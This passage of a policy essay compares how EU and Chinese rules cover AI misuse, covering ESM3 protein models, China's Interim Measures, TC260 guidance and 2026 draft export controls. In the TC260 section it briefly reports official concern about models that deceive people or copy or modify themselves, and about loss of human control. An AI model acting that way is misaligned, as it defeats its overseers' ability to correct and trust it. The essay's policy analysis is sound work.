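The rules for hiring software, which were central to the 2021 bill, will therefore apply more than two years after the rules for frontier models, which negotiators added in 2023. Someone who believes that concern about catastrophic risk draws attention away from present harms could cite this delay, although the new ban deals with a present harm and takes effect a year before the postponed rules, and the package did not postpone the copyright duties for general-purpose models.

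### A protein model outside the rules

ESM3 is a family of AI models that design proteins. A scientist supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters run only on the developer's servers, with safety filters.

ESM3 could help people design vaccines and treatments, but Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that it could also help someone design a biological weapon. They want its developer to have to assess and reduce that risk. Their reading of the law, however, is that the Act probably does not reach it:

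1. Only a general-purpose model can count as a model with systemic risk.
2. A general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act does not define either expression.
3. The Commission's guidelines of 2025 look for more than 10²³ operations of training and an ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video.
4. ESM3 generates proteins, so it appears to fall outside the rules however dangerous it may be.

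ESM3 might still count as a general-purpose model. Another recital treats models with at least a billion parameters and broad self-supervised training as general, and even the smallest version of ESM3 has more than a billion. An annex mentions biological sequences among the types of data the Commission may consider when it designates a model. The guidelines are not binding and call for a case-by-case assessment.

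The main difficulty is the word "general", because ESM3 performs many tasks but all of them concern proteins. If variety within one field were enough, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and storms might also qualify, but the guidelines use weather models as an example of what the rules don't cover.

Qureshi and colleagues also appear to have made a mistake about compute. They attribute 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to the smallest version, which they say learned from 771 billion tokens. The usual formula gives

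6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (771 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ operations,

about 165 times less. The published figure makes much more sense for the version with 98 billion parameters. If so, the free version, which worries them most because anyone can run it without filters, fails the compute test in the guidelines as well as the language test.

Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest ESM3 model would have been at about ten times that threshold. The EU copied the G7's wording on biological weapons but did not adopt the American threshold for biological models.

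How much this gap matters depends on how much such models help an attacker. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small gains can compound across steps. If each of the four became 1.2 times as likely to succeed, and the steps were independent, the chance of completing all seven would roughly double, since 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07. But they based their judgements on the model's documentation, not experiments, and they acknowledge that other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to increase the real danger. An attacker would also need the expertise to use ESM3, a laboratory and materials.

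They would prefer the Commission to read "general" more broadly, designate ESM3 and then revise its guidelines. Legislators could instead amend the Act so that a specialised model can count as a systemic risk, which would take longer but would not stretch the meaning of "general". The EU could also add biological models to its export controls, though these would not address misuse within Europe. None of these measures would remove the free version of ESM3 from the computers of people who already have it, so the main benefit would be covering its successors before their release.

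## China's rules on generative AI

China's binding rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, almost four months before EU negotiators agreed on theirs. The rules do not require anyone to check whether a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Chinese officials warned of terrorists and uncontrollable AI that year, but mostly when addressing other countries. China's technical guidance did not mention weapons until 2024.

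### From the April draft to the final rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published a draft of the rules on 11 April, four weeks after GPT-4 came out. It approved the final version on 23 May, a week before the extinction statement and two months before Amodei testified, so neither is likely to have influenced the text much. Six other government bodies then agreed to it, and the CAC published it on 13 July.

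The table compares DigiChina's translation of the draft *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) with the Cyberspace Administration of China's final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| | April draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public in mainland China |
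| Accuracy | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Services able to influence opinion or mobilise people |
| If a model produces banned content | Filter it and retrain the model within three months | Stop it, remove it, retrain the model and report it, with no fixed deadline |
| Users' identity | Users give their real identity | No such clause; providers sign agreements with registered users |
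| Penalties for serious violations | Suspension or termination, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, plus any penalties in other laws |

Most of the changes helped companies. Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* links them to comments from legal experts, research institutes and technology companies such as Baidu and SenseTime. Companies objected to requirements such as the draft's accuracy rule, which no provider could have met because all language models sometimes invent things. Removing the fines mattered less, since 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) is trivial for a company like Baidu, and Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023) points out that regulators could still impose fines under other laws.

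The draft required providers to cut off users who broke the law or violated business ethics, and its examples included "writing malicious software". The final version dropped that example and removed code from its definition of generative AI. These changes probably made little practical difference, because providers must still act against users who do anything illegal, and must now also keep records and report them. The draft listed malicious software alongside spam and fake comments, which suggests that its drafters were thinking of everyday online abuse rather than cyberattacks on power stations.

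### Whom the rules bind and what they forbid

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface that other companies build on. They also cover foreign services, which the CAC can have blocked. Sun and Zeng note that people in China had been buying ChatGPT logins on the shopping site Taobao, although OpenAI did not accept registrations from the country. The measures exempt companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public.

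Article 4 sets out what providers and users must do. They must uphold "core socialist values" and not produce content that

- incites people to overthrow the socialist system or split the country
- endangers national security or damages the country's image
- promotes terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity
- contains false and harmful information, or anything else that Chinese law prohibits.

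The article also requires measures against discrimination, and respect for intellectual property, privacy and other people's health.

The clause on terrorism is about propaganda, so a chatbot that praised an extremist group would break it, but one that only explained how to make a toxin might not. The ban on endangering national security, or another law, could still cover the toxin instructions. However, these clauses only prohibit certain output and do not require providers to check before release whether their models can give expert help with a pathogen.

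Article 17 requires providers whose services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. By early September 2023, eleven companies had registered and received approval to offer their services, according to Sun and Zeng.

This test selects models by their potential influence on the public, whereas the US and EU thresholds use training compute. A chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people would need an assessment, while a model that designs proteins for a few drug companies would be exempt from the Interim Measures altogether, even if it were much more useful to someone making a weapon. The test suits a government that mainly wants to control information, which Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* identifies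 as Beijing's top priority. Providers also have to prevent discrimination, but the Asia Society notes that no outsider has to check whether they succeed.

The authorities could use the rules to investigate whether AI models have dangerous abilities. During an inspection, a provider must explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help. Under the Interim Measures, regulators must also develop different rules for different classes of service. But neither provision mentions weapons or hacking, and both would help the authorities control information.

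### What officials said in 2023

On 28 April, between the draft and final versions of the rules, the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to developing general-purpose AI, creating an environment that favours innovation, and preventing risks. It did not specify which risks. The list puts development and innovation before risk prevention, which fits how the rules changed over the following weeks.

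China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, was more specific at a Security Council meeting on 18 July, five days after the CAC published the final rules. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) called misuse of AI by terrorists or extremists a significant threat to international peace and security. He compared badly governed AI to a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". He also accused "a certain developed country", clearly the United States, of obstructing other countries' technology in order to dominate the field.

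President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), calls on countries to work together against misuse of AI by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups", to test AI according to its level of risk and to keep it under human control. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, and supports talks on a UN institution to govern AI.

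The Initiative came one day after new US export controls on AI chips. Rhodium Group's *All In* describes the new controls as continuing the approach of the original ones from October 2022. Xi's officials are unlikely to have written the whole Initiative overnight, so its passage on coercive measures was more likely a response to the 2022 controls.

Both Zhang and the Initiative mentioned misuse by terrorists, one of the main fears in Washington and London, but neither said that terrorists might use AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks. Neither statement created a duty for any company. China had the Initiative circulated as a UN General Assembly document, which made it more prominent but not binding.

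### Why China signed the Bletchley Declaration

Two weeks after announcing the Initiative, China joined the Bletchley Park declaration on catastrophic harm from frontier AI. At least three motives for joining are plausible.

The first is real concern. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects warnings from Chinese scientists. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default be catastrophic. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned that a superintelligence might see people "as humans see ants today". Zeng also briefed the Security Council at the July meeting where Zhang spoke, so Chinese diplomats were hearing such views. Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that some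 influential people were worried but not how common the worry was. It also doesn't show whether the worry affected the decision to sign.

China also wanted to help write international rules. The Interim Measures encourage China's participation in drafting them, and Slaughter and May suggested that China might use its early start to influence the global debate. The G7, to which China does not belong, had just published its code of conduct. If China had stayed away from the Bletchley summit, other countries would again have discussed the most capable models without it.

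Finally, attending the Bletchley summit helped China argue against US export controls, because cutting a country off from chips on security grounds is harder to justify when that country is cooperating on safety. But the declaration does not mention chips or export controls, so China gained at most a stronger argument against the controls.

The declaration also imposed no binding duties and let each country choose its own policies, as Zhang had asked in July, so China's signature is weak evidence for any of the three motives. The wish for a say in international AI rules has the most support, because it appears in Zhang's remarks, the Initiative and the Interim Measures. What China later told its own companies is better evidence of real concern about misuse.

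### Weapons in the technical guidance

At the end of February 2024, TC260, a Chinese standards committee, issued safety requirements for generative AI services. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the document sets the standard for the security assessment in Article 17. Companies that need to pass the assessment therefore have good reason to follow the document, even though it is not a law.

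In *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, as translated in AGORA, TC260 told providers to pay attention to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It also urged caution about models that might deceive people or copy or modify themselves. These dangers are similar to the three in Biden's definition of a dangerous model, published four months earlier.

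The requirements on content were much more precise. Wasil and Durgin quote a rule requiring providers to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" requests three times in a row or five times in a day. An earlier draft, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, measured quality by the share of samples free of 31 listed risks. An inspector can check numbers like these much more easily than whether a company has paid attention to biological weapons, which the company could claim without having run a test. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025.

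TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* of September 2024 was meant to carry out Xi's Initiative, but it describes misuse in far more detail. It warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and could help attackers find and exploit software flaws automatically. The framework again closely resembles Biden's order.

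Under the framework, developers are instructed not to train AI on sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). The wording is strict, but the framework is neither a mandatory regulation nor a national standard, according to DataGuidance's *Overview of AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, so a developer that ignores it does not break any rule.

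A second version followed on 15 September 2025, with the same structure but more on catastrophic risks, including loss of human control over advanced systems. The Carnegie Endowment calls one passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The framework, quoted in China Daily, warns that extremists or terrorists could acquire the know-how to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

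TC260 attributes part of the danger to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers a question. If a developer removes every paper on a pathogen from the training data but lets the model search the internet, the model can still find those papers when a user asks about the pathogen. Removing the data may make the model worse at interpreting what it finds, but the developer would also need to restrict what the model retrieves or have it refuse to answer.

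The second framework is also guidance. It and the 2024 requirements are good evidence that Chinese officials took the danger seriously enough to describe it to their own industry. But so far they have attached penalties to the rules on content and largely left companies to manage catastrophic risk.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

China came closer to a binding rule against misuse on 16 October 2026, when its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. Companies would be banned from exporting six of them and would need a licence to export the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

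The commerce ministry gave misuse as one of its reasons for proposing to add AI to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. In a statement reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), it said that AI which writes and alters malicious code could be used against infrastructure, defence and government systems. The ministry said that "non-state actors" or malicious organisations might endanger the security of China and of humanity if they obtained such AI. It also wanted to keep AI under human control.

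Two items in China's draft export controls probably reflect a fear of cyberattacks. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code that can attack computer systems and evade detection. Exporters would need a licence for AI tools that find software flaws and meet certain benchmarks. The lighter treatment of these tools makes sense because defenders use them too.

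Biology is less prominent. The draft would ban exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, but it lists them under biomedicine. None of the AI items in Akin's summary concerns models that could help design a pathogen.

Most of the other items have simpler explanations. These items include chip designs, software for large computing clusters, and translation tools for Chinese and minority languages, along with non-AI technologies such as solar panels and gene therapies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) divides the AI controls into those that mainly protect intellectual property and those that mainly protect state security, though it adds that Xi treats protecting intellectual property as part of state security. Trade is another motive. Wendy Cutler, quoted in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), saw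 the draft as a further step in Beijing's efforts to control exports of strategic goods to the United States and others. The ministry denied that the draft was aimed at any country.

The controls on large models show the mixture of motives. An exporter would need a licence for a model's parameters, source code or other core technology if the model met any one of three conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute
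- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety, training efficiency or amount of use.

The first threshold is the same as the one in Biden's revoked order and California's SB 53. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by 20 October, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four released Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters.

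A model can meet the second condition while falling far short of the first because many Chinese models use only a small part of themselves for each token. Take a model with 2.4 trillion parameters that uses 95 billion at a time. If its developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens, the usual formula would give

6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

It would need about 175 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. The condition on parameters therefore lets the rule cover Chinese models that the American threshold alone would not have covered. The third condition has less to do with danger, because being popular or cheap to train makes a model commercially valuable but no more useful to a terrorist.

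The exemptions also fit commercial motives better than fear of misuse. The controls would not cover technology that is already public. A company could get a licence automatically to publish a new large model's parameters, but might have to apply for an ordinary licence to install the same model on a foreign customer's machines. If misuse were the main worry, publication would face the stricter check, because it cannot be undone.

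Foreigners could also still use restricted models through apps and programming interfaces. The criminals who used ARTEX, the automated hacking program, mostly ran cheap Chinese models, and export controls would probably not have stopped them. The controls would also not address misuse inside China.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the controls were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). One part has been binding since 16 October and requires anyone exporting a listed technology to register the export with the commerce ministry first, even if the export had already begun. Registration gives the ministry a record of who is exporting what, but it is not a licence. Chinese AI companies also still work under strict content controls and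 a licensing regime, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).
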